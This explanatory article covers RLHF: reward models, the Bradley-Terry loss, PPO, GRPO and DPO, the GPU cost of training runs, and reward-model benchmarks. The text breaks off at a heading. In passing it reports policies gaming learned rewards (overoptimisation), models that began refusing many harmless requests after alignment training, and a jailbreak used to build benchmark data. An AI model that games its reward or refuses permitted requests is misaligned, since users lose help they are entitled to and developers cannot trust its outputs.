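# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its cost: can reward-model benchmarks stand in for training runs?

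## What is RLHF, and what does the reward model do in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token (a word or part of one).

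RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. No program can check a letter of condolence for tact the way it can check a sum, but most readers could pick the better of two letters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the field's founding question as whether simple preference signals could be enough to solve hard problems.

### The pipeline

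After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer instead, using the same next-token prediction on prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning needs this step first because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose search queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, so the rewards differed and reinforcement learning could strengthen the successful behaviour.

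The developers then collect preference pairs. They sample several responses to one prompt, and annotators judge which are better. The better response in each pair is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", so a ranking of four responses yields six pairs. The developers use these pairs to train the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model and learns to output a single score for a prompt and response. They then train the policy to produce responses that score highly, and test it with human judges or on benchmarks. These tests measure the policy's downstream performance, which determines how useful the reward model is.

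Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for RLHF with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels because the reward model supplied the scores. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, the contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

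Mostly the same people supplied the training preferences and judged the result, which could have biased the evaluation in InstructGPT's favor. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The training also lowered scores on some public language benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text. They also point out that the last two training stages can be repeated, with a new reward model trained on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

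### From comparisons to scores

Annotators supply verdicts ("this one is better"), while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use this standard form, where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses and *r* is the reward model's score:

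$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the following loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) \,-\, r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

If the reward model gives the first response a score of 2.0 and the second 1.0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the annotator chose the first response, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the reward model is larger. With equal scores, the predicted probability would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69.

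The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, as do −5.0 and −6.0. A single score therefore means little. In *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 paper from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues ran one public reward model over several sets of preference pairs. In one set, the chosen responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The model scored the chosen responses higher on average in both sets, but the scores have no common zero, so the negative averages don't show that the second set is worse.

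### What policy training maximises

With a reward model in hand, the developers adjust the policy π to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the reward model's score averaged over many prompts and the policy's responses to them. The second term is a penalty for drift. It uses KL divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, which is normally the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some response, that response contributes ln 10, or 2.3, to the divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23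 points of reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the real standard that the annotators' preferences reflect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this standard the ground truth reward. Nobody can compute it, so training raises the reward model's score in the hope that the ground truth reward rises too. This becomes less likely as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the policy may reach responses that score well but are bad (overoptimisation). Staying close to the starting policy also helps preserve what the model learned earlier. Chang and colleagues tested the penalty while training a model to search the web. Without it, the policy's entropy, a measure of the randomness in its choice of tokens, drifted from 0.72 to 1.12. With a penalty coefficient of just 0.001, entropy rose to 0.94 and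 accuracy on held-out questions improved alongside.

### One step of PPO

The classic algorithm for this job is proximal policy optimization (PPO). One step runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty comes off the score. Say the reward model gives 2.0 and the penalty is 0.2, which leaves 1.8.
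3. **Estimate the advantage.** A further network, the value model or critic, predicts how much reward the policy could expect at this point. If it predicted 1.5, the response did 0.3 better than expected, and that surplus is its advantage. Real implementations make the estimate token by token.
4. **Update.** The algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse-than-expected responses less so. PPO limits the size of the change: once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value, often 20% up or down, the objective offers nothing for pushing it further.

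Each score is compared with an expected score because raw scores also depend on the prompt. A mediocre answer to an easy prompt may score 1.8, while an excellent answer to a hard one may score 0.5. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that the critic, which predicts the expected score, reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Each update changes the policy, so it must write new responses for the next step, which is one reason RLHF takes far more compute than fine-tuning on fixed examples.

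### GRPO, DPO and best-of-N sampling

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's training loop and uses the reward model in the same way, but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Subtracting that average turns rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 into advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes information about how far apart the rewards were. Chang and colleagues calculate that in a group of sixteen responses, a single success receives an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or a tenth of a point.

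Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reinforcement-learning loop. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Training uses no separate reward model, though one may have been used beforehand to help select the pairs.

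In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. This uses the reward model at inference time, without changing the policy's weights.

### Choosing a reward model

Razin and colleagues describe the reward-model stage as "training or selection", because a team can use a public reward model instead of training its own. Many reward models are available, and Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100, some of them newly trained for the purpose. A team with several candidates must choose one before it knows how the policy will turn out.

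Research on choosing a reward model usually reports the correlation between the candidates' benchmark scores and the downstream performance each one led to. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from 1 (an exact rising line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (an exact falling line). Spearman correlation applies the same measure to the candidates' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both sets put the candidates in the same order.

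### Reward models in the recipes of 2026

In InstructGPT, a learned reward model supplied the reward for all of the reinforcement learning. Current recipes also use other sources. When a program can check whether an answer is right, by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code, developers use the program instead. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the results combine into one score, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

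NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) combines the approaches. The model first trains in 21 environments that cover areas such as mathematics, code, safety and tool use, then on software-engineering tasks with real tests, and then in a separate RLHF stage for instruction following and the quality of interaction. The reward model in that last stage is generative. It is a large language model further trained on human preference data and guided by written principles, so it differs little from a judge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar model to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for sixteen responses.

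The older kind of reward model, which outputs a single score and is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, is still in use. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of eight stages because a learned reward is the easiest to game, and starting late limits how long the policy trains against it. They used GRPO to train against an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative-writing prompts. A language model judged the responses, so these gains don't directly measure human preference. When the team tried a more varied set of prompts, which the reward model could not score reliably, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so they returned to simpler prompts.

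Other developers have dropped the separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rule-based checks where possible and replaces conventional scalar reward models elsewhere with the policy itself, which judges answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek's engineers still collect some human annotations, but say that a small, diverse set is enough. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. The DPO stage raised scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval by 12.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 33.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, but over the alignment stages both models also began to refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work with checkable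 outcomes.

These are the recipes that developers chose to publish. Lambert notes that the most complex recent models were released without full training details, so it is hard to know how much the leading commercial systems rely on learned reward models. Developers who move to rubrics and judges still have to choose which model does the scoring. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that sends each response to rule-based checks, a rubric or both. It cautions that accuracy and similar standard measures are not enough to pick a reliable reward model for training agents, because they can hide the failures that matter once optimisation starts.

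## What does an RLHF experiment cost?

The direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it. For a policy of 8 billion parameters, one such run takes several hundred GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Scoring the same reward model on a benchmark takes minutes. Much of the difference arises because language models generate text one token at a time. A single run is also rarely conclusive, and each repeat adds more GPU-hours.

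### Four models in memory

PPO in its usual form keeps four language models loaded at once. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *EFFICIENT RLHF*, describe the standard arrangement:

| Model | Starts as | During PPO | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The fine-tuned model | Learns | Writes the responses |
| Reference | The same fine-tuned model | Stays frozen | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
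| Reward | The trained reward model | Stays frozen | Scores each response |
| Value | A copy of the reward model | Learns | Predicts the reward to expect |

A frozen model needs memory for little more than its weights, which take up 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, a common precision. A model being trained needs several times as much. Training stores at least four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient (which indicates how to adjust the weight), and two running averages based on past gradients, which are used by Adam, the usual optimiser. It also stores the activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until the gradients are computed.

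For Llama 7B, Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO would need 220 GB of memory per GPU, roughly half for the models and half for activations. Their GPUs had 80 GB each. They scaled up to get this estimate because they considered full PPO too expensive to run. They measured 68 GB for PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Hydra-PPO lets all four roles share one base model, with one set of added weights for the policy and another for the value model. This reduced the memory needed for the models from 53 GB to 16 GB. The freed memory made room to process four samples at a time instead of one, and the time per sample dropped from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. With a smaller model of 1.3 billion parameters, however, ordinary LoRA training gave better results than Hydra-PPO.

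Larger projects spread the four models over many machines. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on twelve machines with eight A100 GPUs each. The policy ran on eight machines, the value model on two, and the reward and reference models on one each. The team used more machines than an 8-billion-parameter model needs because they wanted to encounter the problems that arise with 70-billion-parameter models. GRPO needs fewer resources because it drops the value model, one of the two models that are trained.

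### Why writing the responses takes so long

The GPU runs the whole policy once for each token, and it can't start on a token until it has the previous one. A 1,000-token response therefore takes 1,000 passes in sequence, and each pass reads all the weights from the GPU's memory. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes a second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds and the full response takes at least 7 seconds. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time because the data hasn't arrived. Scoring is much quicker because the reward model can process all 1,000 tokens of a finished response in a single pass.

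Generating many responses at once is faster because each read of the weights serves all of them. But each response in progress needs its own working memory, and four models on the same GPUs leave little room for it, so fewer responses can be generated at once and generation slows down.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, profiled PPO on LLaMA2 7B with A100s and found that generating responses took 80% of the training time. To reduce this, they placed the four models on separate GPUs and used vLLM, software built for fast inference, for generation. Generation then took between 47% and 61% of the total for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The passes through the reward, reference and value models took between 5% and 21%, and the updates took most of the rest. The 80% figure therefore describes one software setup in early 2024.

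Since then responses have grown longer, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO in two stages to train two models to reason in Cantonese. One had 8 billion parameters and the other had 30 billion, with about 3 billion active per token. The first stage used school arithmetic with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. The second stage used harder tasks with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and generation's share of a typical step rose to 81% and 87%.

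The larger model's responses in that second stage averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit. These took up most of the time because the update couldn't start until they were finished. Faster software had brought the share down, but longer responses pushed it back to its 2024 level.

The Cantonese runs used programmatic checks as rewards, including one for whether the text was in Cantonese, instead of a learned reward model. The checks took about 11 seconds in total over the 150 steps of the first stage. A learned reward model would need memory and add scoring passes, though the OpenRLHF timings suggest the passes would add a modest amount of time.

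### What one run costs

These are the GPU-hours for four training runs on models of moderate size:

| Run | Year | GPU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8B policy (Hu and colleagues) | 2023 | A100 | 730 |
| PPO, 8B policy (Malik and colleagues) | 2025 | H100 | 768 |
| GRPO with programmatic rewards, 8B (Cheng and colleagues) | 2026 | H100 | 441 |
| GRPO with programmatic rewards, 30B (Cheng and colleagues) | 2026 | H100 | 1,256 |

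The runs in these rows took on the order of hundreds of GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter policy and more than a thousand for a larger one. The rows can't be compared more precisely than that, because an H100 does considerably more work in an hour than an A100, and the runs differ in the number and length of their responses.

In the 2023 experiment, Hu and colleagues compared PPO with a method that labels existing responses with their reward scores and then fine-tunes the model on them, without sampling new responses during training. With the same 100,000 samples, this method took 65 GPU-hours, 9% of PPO's 730, and human rankers and GPT-4 both rated the resulting models about equal. The team warned that they had not fully optimised their PPO system. In the OpenRLHF timing tests, a 7-billion-parameter policy needed 471 seconds on 16 GPUs for 1,024 prompts, or 2.1 GPU-hours. At that rate,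 100,000 prompts would take about 200 GPU-hours. This is an extrapolation, and the responses may have differed in length, but it suggests that the software accounted for a large part of the 730 GPU-hours.

In the same timings, GPU time grew faster than model size. With 70 billion parameters, 1,024 prompts took 40 GPU-hours, 19 times the GPU time for a model a tenth of the size. A run of 100,000 prompts on the larger model would take about 3,900 GPU-hours.

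Reinforcement learning also took up most of the Cantonese project's GPU budget. It took 1,697 GPU-hours across the two models, about six times the 283 used for supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined. An appendix to the paper gives 327 GPU-hours for all the earlier stages, including further pretraining. That conflicts with the stage-by-stage figures, which list the pretraining separately as 302 hours on Google's TPU chips, so 283 is the safer number.

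### A full bill: RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues give the best itemised account of what it costs to study reward models. They used mainly H100s, and they report the number of runs, the time each took and the overall total. The last column multiplies the number of runs by the time per run.

| Item | Number | GPU-hours each | GPU-hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluations | 160 | 0.19 | 30 |
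| Training 8B reward models, one epoch | about 120 | 64 | 7,680 |
| Training 70B reward models | 5 | 1,280 | 6,400 |
| PPO runs (2 days on 16 GPUs) | 17 | 768 | 13,056 |
| Sum of these items | | | about 27,200 |
| Reported total for the project | | | 55,000 |

One PPO run therefore used as much GPU time as about 4,000 benchmark evaluations (768 divided by 0.19). The ratio depends on the reward model. An average 8-billion-parameter model took 8 minutes to evaluate, which makes the ratio nearly 5,800 if the evaluation ran on a single GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes, which lowers the ratio. These ratios exclude the work of building the benchmark, which its developers do once and its users don't have to repeat.

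The 4,000 figure applies to a team choosing among reward models that already exist. A team that trains its own candidates also needs compute for that training. One epoch of training for an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 64 GPU-hours, so a PPO run takes only 12 times as much compute as training the reward model it tests. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model takes 1,280 GPU-hours, which is more than a PPO run on the 8-billion-parameter policy.

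The listed items account for only about half of the 55,000 GPU-hours. Some of the smaller reward models trained for two or three epochs, but even if all 120 had trained for two, some 20,000 GPU-hours would remain. The project also included many intermediate evaluations, best-of-N tests with 113 reward models, and PPO runs under varied settings. If the count of 17 PPO runs includes only one per reward model, the runs under other settings are part of the remainder too. The paper does not break the remainder down further. Anyone who plans a similar study from the headline runs alone should expect to use about twice as many GPU-hours as planned.

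### What multiplies the bill

PPO has many settings, and the right ones aren't known in advance. Hu and colleagues list the KL penalty, learning rate and batch size among the values that are hard to tune, and warn that bad choices can make the policy collapse. A reward model may therefore do badly in a comparison only because the settings didn't suit it, so a fair test tries several settings for each candidate. Malik and colleagues tried a variety of settings and reported the best result. When reward models from a different lineage than the policy did poorly, they repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05) to check that the penalty wasn't the cause.

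Chance is another reason to repeat a run. The random seed determines choices such as the order of the prompts and which tokens the policy samples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different policies. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, two reward models with the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Without repeats, nobody can tell whether a gap of that size comes from the reward models or from chance. Yet small teams give up repeats first. Cheng and colleagues ran each post-training stage only once per model and tried no alternative settings, because they lacked the compute.

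They still had to pay for failures. The second stage of the 30-billion-parameter model took four attempts:

1. The first ran for 115 steps. The policy's entropy fell by 82%.
2. The second added a correction for the mismatch between the software that generated responses and the software that trained on them. It was more stable, but entropy still fell by 54% in 79 steps.
3. The third ran out of memory after two steps.
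4. The fourth used a lower learning rate and a looser upper limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. It completed all 300 steps.

The three failed runs used about 775 GPU-hours, bringing the total for reinforcement learning to 2,472, 46% more than the successful runs alone. In the first attempt, the reward on held-out prompts reached 0.492, higher than in any later attempt, while entropy was collapsing, so a team watching only the reward would have continued the run.

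On a dataset of StackExchange questions, Santacroce and colleagues found that policies trained with LoRA-PPO learned to repeat their answers, and several attempts did not fix the problem.

Testing the policy also takes compute. A training run saves copies of the policy along the way, called checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. Malik and colleagues chose the intermediate checkpoint with the highest average score over nine tasks, which requires testing several checkpoints per run. For each test the policy has to write out its answers, which is again the slow part of the work.

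In the Cantonese project, the 30-billion-parameter model generated 133 million tokens in one pass through the evaluation before reinforcement learning, compared with roughly 213 million in the whole second stage of its reinforcement learning (300 steps of 192 responses, at 3,700 tokens each). The evaluation count was unusually high because a quarter of the responses looped until they hit the length limit. The 8-billion-parameter model generated 17 million tokens at the same point.

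Human evaluation adds labour that GPU-hours don't include. Each new policy produces new answers, so old votes can't be reused. Hu and colleagues ranked five models' answers to 160 prompts by hand, which meant reading 800 answers. Even so, 160 prompts is a small sample. The OpenRLHF team used the same number to compare PPO and DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 63.5% of the time and DPO beat it 60.1% of the time, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. The 3.4-point gap between the methods is smaller than either standard error. If the gap is real and the two comparisons are independent, detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 prompts. Human evaluation would need a similar number for each pair of policies that close.

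These factors multiply. A team comparing five reward models, with three settings for each and three seeds for each setting, would need 45 runs. At 768 GPU-hours per run, that is 34,560 GPU-hours, before any failures or final tests. Five benchmark evaluations would take less than one GPU-hour.

### Days and dollars

GPU-hours measure how much computing a team uses, not how long it waits. A PPO run in the RewardBench 2 setup takes two days, and the benchmark takes 8 minutes. On one block of 16 GPUs, the 17 runs would take 34 days in sequence. With 272 GPUs, they could all finish in two days for the same number of GPU-hours, but only if the team already knew which 17 runs it wanted. Researchers often use the result of one run to decide what to try next, so they have to wait two days to learn whether a change to the reward model helped.

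Queues for GPUs can add to the wait. Cheng and colleagues used a shared university cluster. Their DPO run for the larger model ran out of memory on 16 GPUs, and they could complete it only because 32 happened to be free one day. They never got that many again, so they ran the reinforcement learning on 16.

The price of a GPU-hour varies with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one PPO run would cost $1,536, the 45-run comparison about $69,000, and one benchmark evaluation 38 cents. The ratio between the cost of a run and the cost of an evaluation is the same at any price, as long as both use the same kind of GPU.

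A project also has costs that a GPU count leaves out. To build the preference pairs for DPO, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, judge 243,400 responses for each of their two models. A company paid the fees for the commercial models, and Google's research programme supplied the TPUs for pretraining.

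## How does a benchmark score a reward model without training a policy?

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with stored responses, and its developers have already decided which response to each prompt is best. The reward model scores the responses, and a short program counts how often the best one gets the highest score. This doesn't require training a policy, and the slow part, generating text, happened once, when the developers collected the responses.

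### One item, start to finish

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with real scores.

1. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks.
2. The benchmark stores two responses that differ by one word. The better one correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The worse one says entanglement, which is a different phenomenon.
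3. The reward model reads the prompt with each response in turn. It gives the better response 4.48 and the worse one 4.47.
4. The program compares the two numbers. The better response came first, so the item counts as correct.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model scores the better response higher, regardless of the gap between the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a predicted 50.25% chance that a person prefers the better response, but it counts as much toward accuracy as a gap of 5.

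The same test works for a policy trained with DPO. Its score is the log-probability ratio between the policy and its reference model, so the policy doesn't need to generate text either. The reference model makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues compared models trained on the same preference dataset, Nectar, the DPO model scored 58.8% on their benchmark with its reference model and 44.6% without it, while an ordinary reward model scored 54.1%.

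Language models used as judges are the exception, because they have to write out a verdict. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting them. In one, the judge saw all the responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a judge got half a point if the correct response tied with one other for the top rating. For each judge, they reported the score from whichever method worked better.

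### RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, in March 2024. Until then, researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of preference datasets. Annotators disagreed so often in those datasets that accuracy topped out between 60% and 70%. RewardBench instead uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement. It has 2,985 trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, in four sections:

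- **Chat (358):** ordinary requests, mostly with a strong model's response against a weak model's.
- **Chat Hard (456):** trick questions and near misses, such as a fluent answer to a slightly different question.
- **Safety (740):** refusals of dangerous requests against harmful answers, and useful answers to harmless requests against needless refusals.
- **Reasoning (1,431):** correct code against code with a bug, in six programming languages, and correct mathematical solutions against wrong ones.

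The final score is a weighted average of the section accuracies. A fifth section, made up of the older preference test sets, gets half weight because its labels are noisy. A reward model that guesses at random would get 50%.

In an early version of the leaderboard, the best model scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. Eighteen of the top twenty models scored above 90 on Chat. These scores are high partly because a strong model's answers differ from a weak model's in more than quality. In the easiest Chat subset, the chosen responses average 591 tokens including the prompt, while the rejected ones average 167. A rule that always picked the longer response would do well there. The developers included another subset with responses of similar length to offset this.

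### RM-Bench: same content, different style

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate a response's content from its style. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most of the pairs, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For chat prompts, they used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong answer. For dangerous requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

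They then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Three versions of the chosen response against three versions of the rejected one make nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
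- **Hard:** the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

A third response in the cat example shows what goes wrong in the hard group. It repeats the entanglement error but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model scored it 4.66, higher than the correct response's 4.48.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of nearly 40 models, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%. While Skywork favoured elaborate answers, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct leaned towards plainer ones, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. Neither bias would be visible in an overall accuracy figure.

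### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unpublished conversations between real users and chatbots, collected with the users' consent. The team started with about 3,000 prompts, filtered them by hand and with software, and checked the remaining prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models.

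Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones. One prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct response says it is acute and scalene, and the three wrong ones all say it is obtuse. The reward model earns the point only if it scores the correct response above all three.

Guessing the correct response out of four yields 25%, compared with 50% for pairs, which leaves more room between a weak reward model and chance. The format also lowers scores. Suppose a reward model ranks any given pair correctly 90% of the time. It must now rank the correct response above all three others, and if those comparisons were independent, it would do so 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The comparisons share the same correct response, so they are not independent and the drop is usually smaller, but a score of 73 can reflect the same ability as a score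 of 90 on pairs.

Scores can also fall below chance. The team trained some reward models on preference data with reversed labels as a control, and the worst of the weak models in its training experiments scored 6.1.

The six domains differ in where the wrong responses come from and in how the team checked the labels:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong responses | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
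| Factuality | 475 | Models' own errors, plus errors they made on instruction | Agreement of two language models, with spot checks |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Models' own failures to meet a constraint | A program, then a person |
| Math | 183 | Models' own errors | Majority vote, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Models' own failures, plus failures induced by prompting | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a person |
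| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | A check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Written for the benchmark with help from AI models | A person |

For factuality, GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. After the team assembled the sets of four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each. The team discarded the sets where the two models disagreed, about 30% of them.

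In the precise instruction domain, each prompt includes an added constraint that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". All four responses come from the same model, because otherwise an item might compare a poor answer that meets the constraint with an excellent one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

For mathematics, the team sampled five answers from each of several models and took the most common answer as correct. Llama 3.1 8B then compared each response with that answer, because exact matching mishandles differences in rounding and units. Llama's judgements were also imperfect, so the team checked every item by hand.

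The safety labels depend most on judgement. The team left out categories where developers disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective questions. But in one published example, they labelled a refusal to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun as the right response. A developer who wants a more permissive model might label that item the other way, and its reward model would lose points for doing what the developer intended.

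The responses come from human writers and 20 different models. This variety matters because reward models tend to favour text from related models. The team had eight models answer 977 prompts and found that a reward model ranked its own base model's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did. If one model had written all the responses, the benchmark could have favoured reward models from the same family.

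The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a domain with few prompts counts as much as one with many. Each of the 160 precise instruction prompts therefore has about three times the weight of each of the 495 Focus prompts.

### The Ties score

Some questions have many equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct ones. A reward model should put all of them above any wrong answer, and it should also have no strong favourite among them. The Ties domain tests both:

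1. Does every correct answer score higher than every wrong one?
2. Is the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones?

The invented scores below illustrate the method with three of the seven colours. The gap is the lowest correct score minus the highest wrong score, and the spread is the highest correct score minus the lowest correct score.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
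|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Green (correct) | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 | 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Spread | 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 | 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.0 |
| Test 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Test 2 | Pass | Fail |

Model B makes no ranking errors, so its ordinary accuracy would be 100%. But a policy trained with it would gain only 0.5 points by switching from pink to violet, and 5 points by switching from violet to red. Most of the training signal would push the policy to answer "red" every time. If model B had given violet 2.0 instead of 3.0, it would have failed the first test as well, because pink would have outranked a correct answer. The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two tests.

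### Where the prompts come from

A benchmark should predict how well a policy will do on tests after training. Many benchmarks take their prompts from those same tests. RewardBench took prompts from AlpacaEval and MT Bench, which developers use to evaluate chat models. RM-Bench took some of its safety prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful requests that can look alike. Liu and colleagues then used XSTest as one of the policy tests when they measured how well RM-Bench predicts training results.

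Reusing prompts in this way can make a forecast look better than it is. A reward model that has learned the right answers to a particular set of prompts will score well on the benchmark, and it may also produce a policy that does well on those prompts. The two results then agree, but a developer learns little from them about performance on prompts the reward model hasn't seen. This is the main reason Malik and colleagues took the time to obtain new prompts.

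### Who decides which response is better

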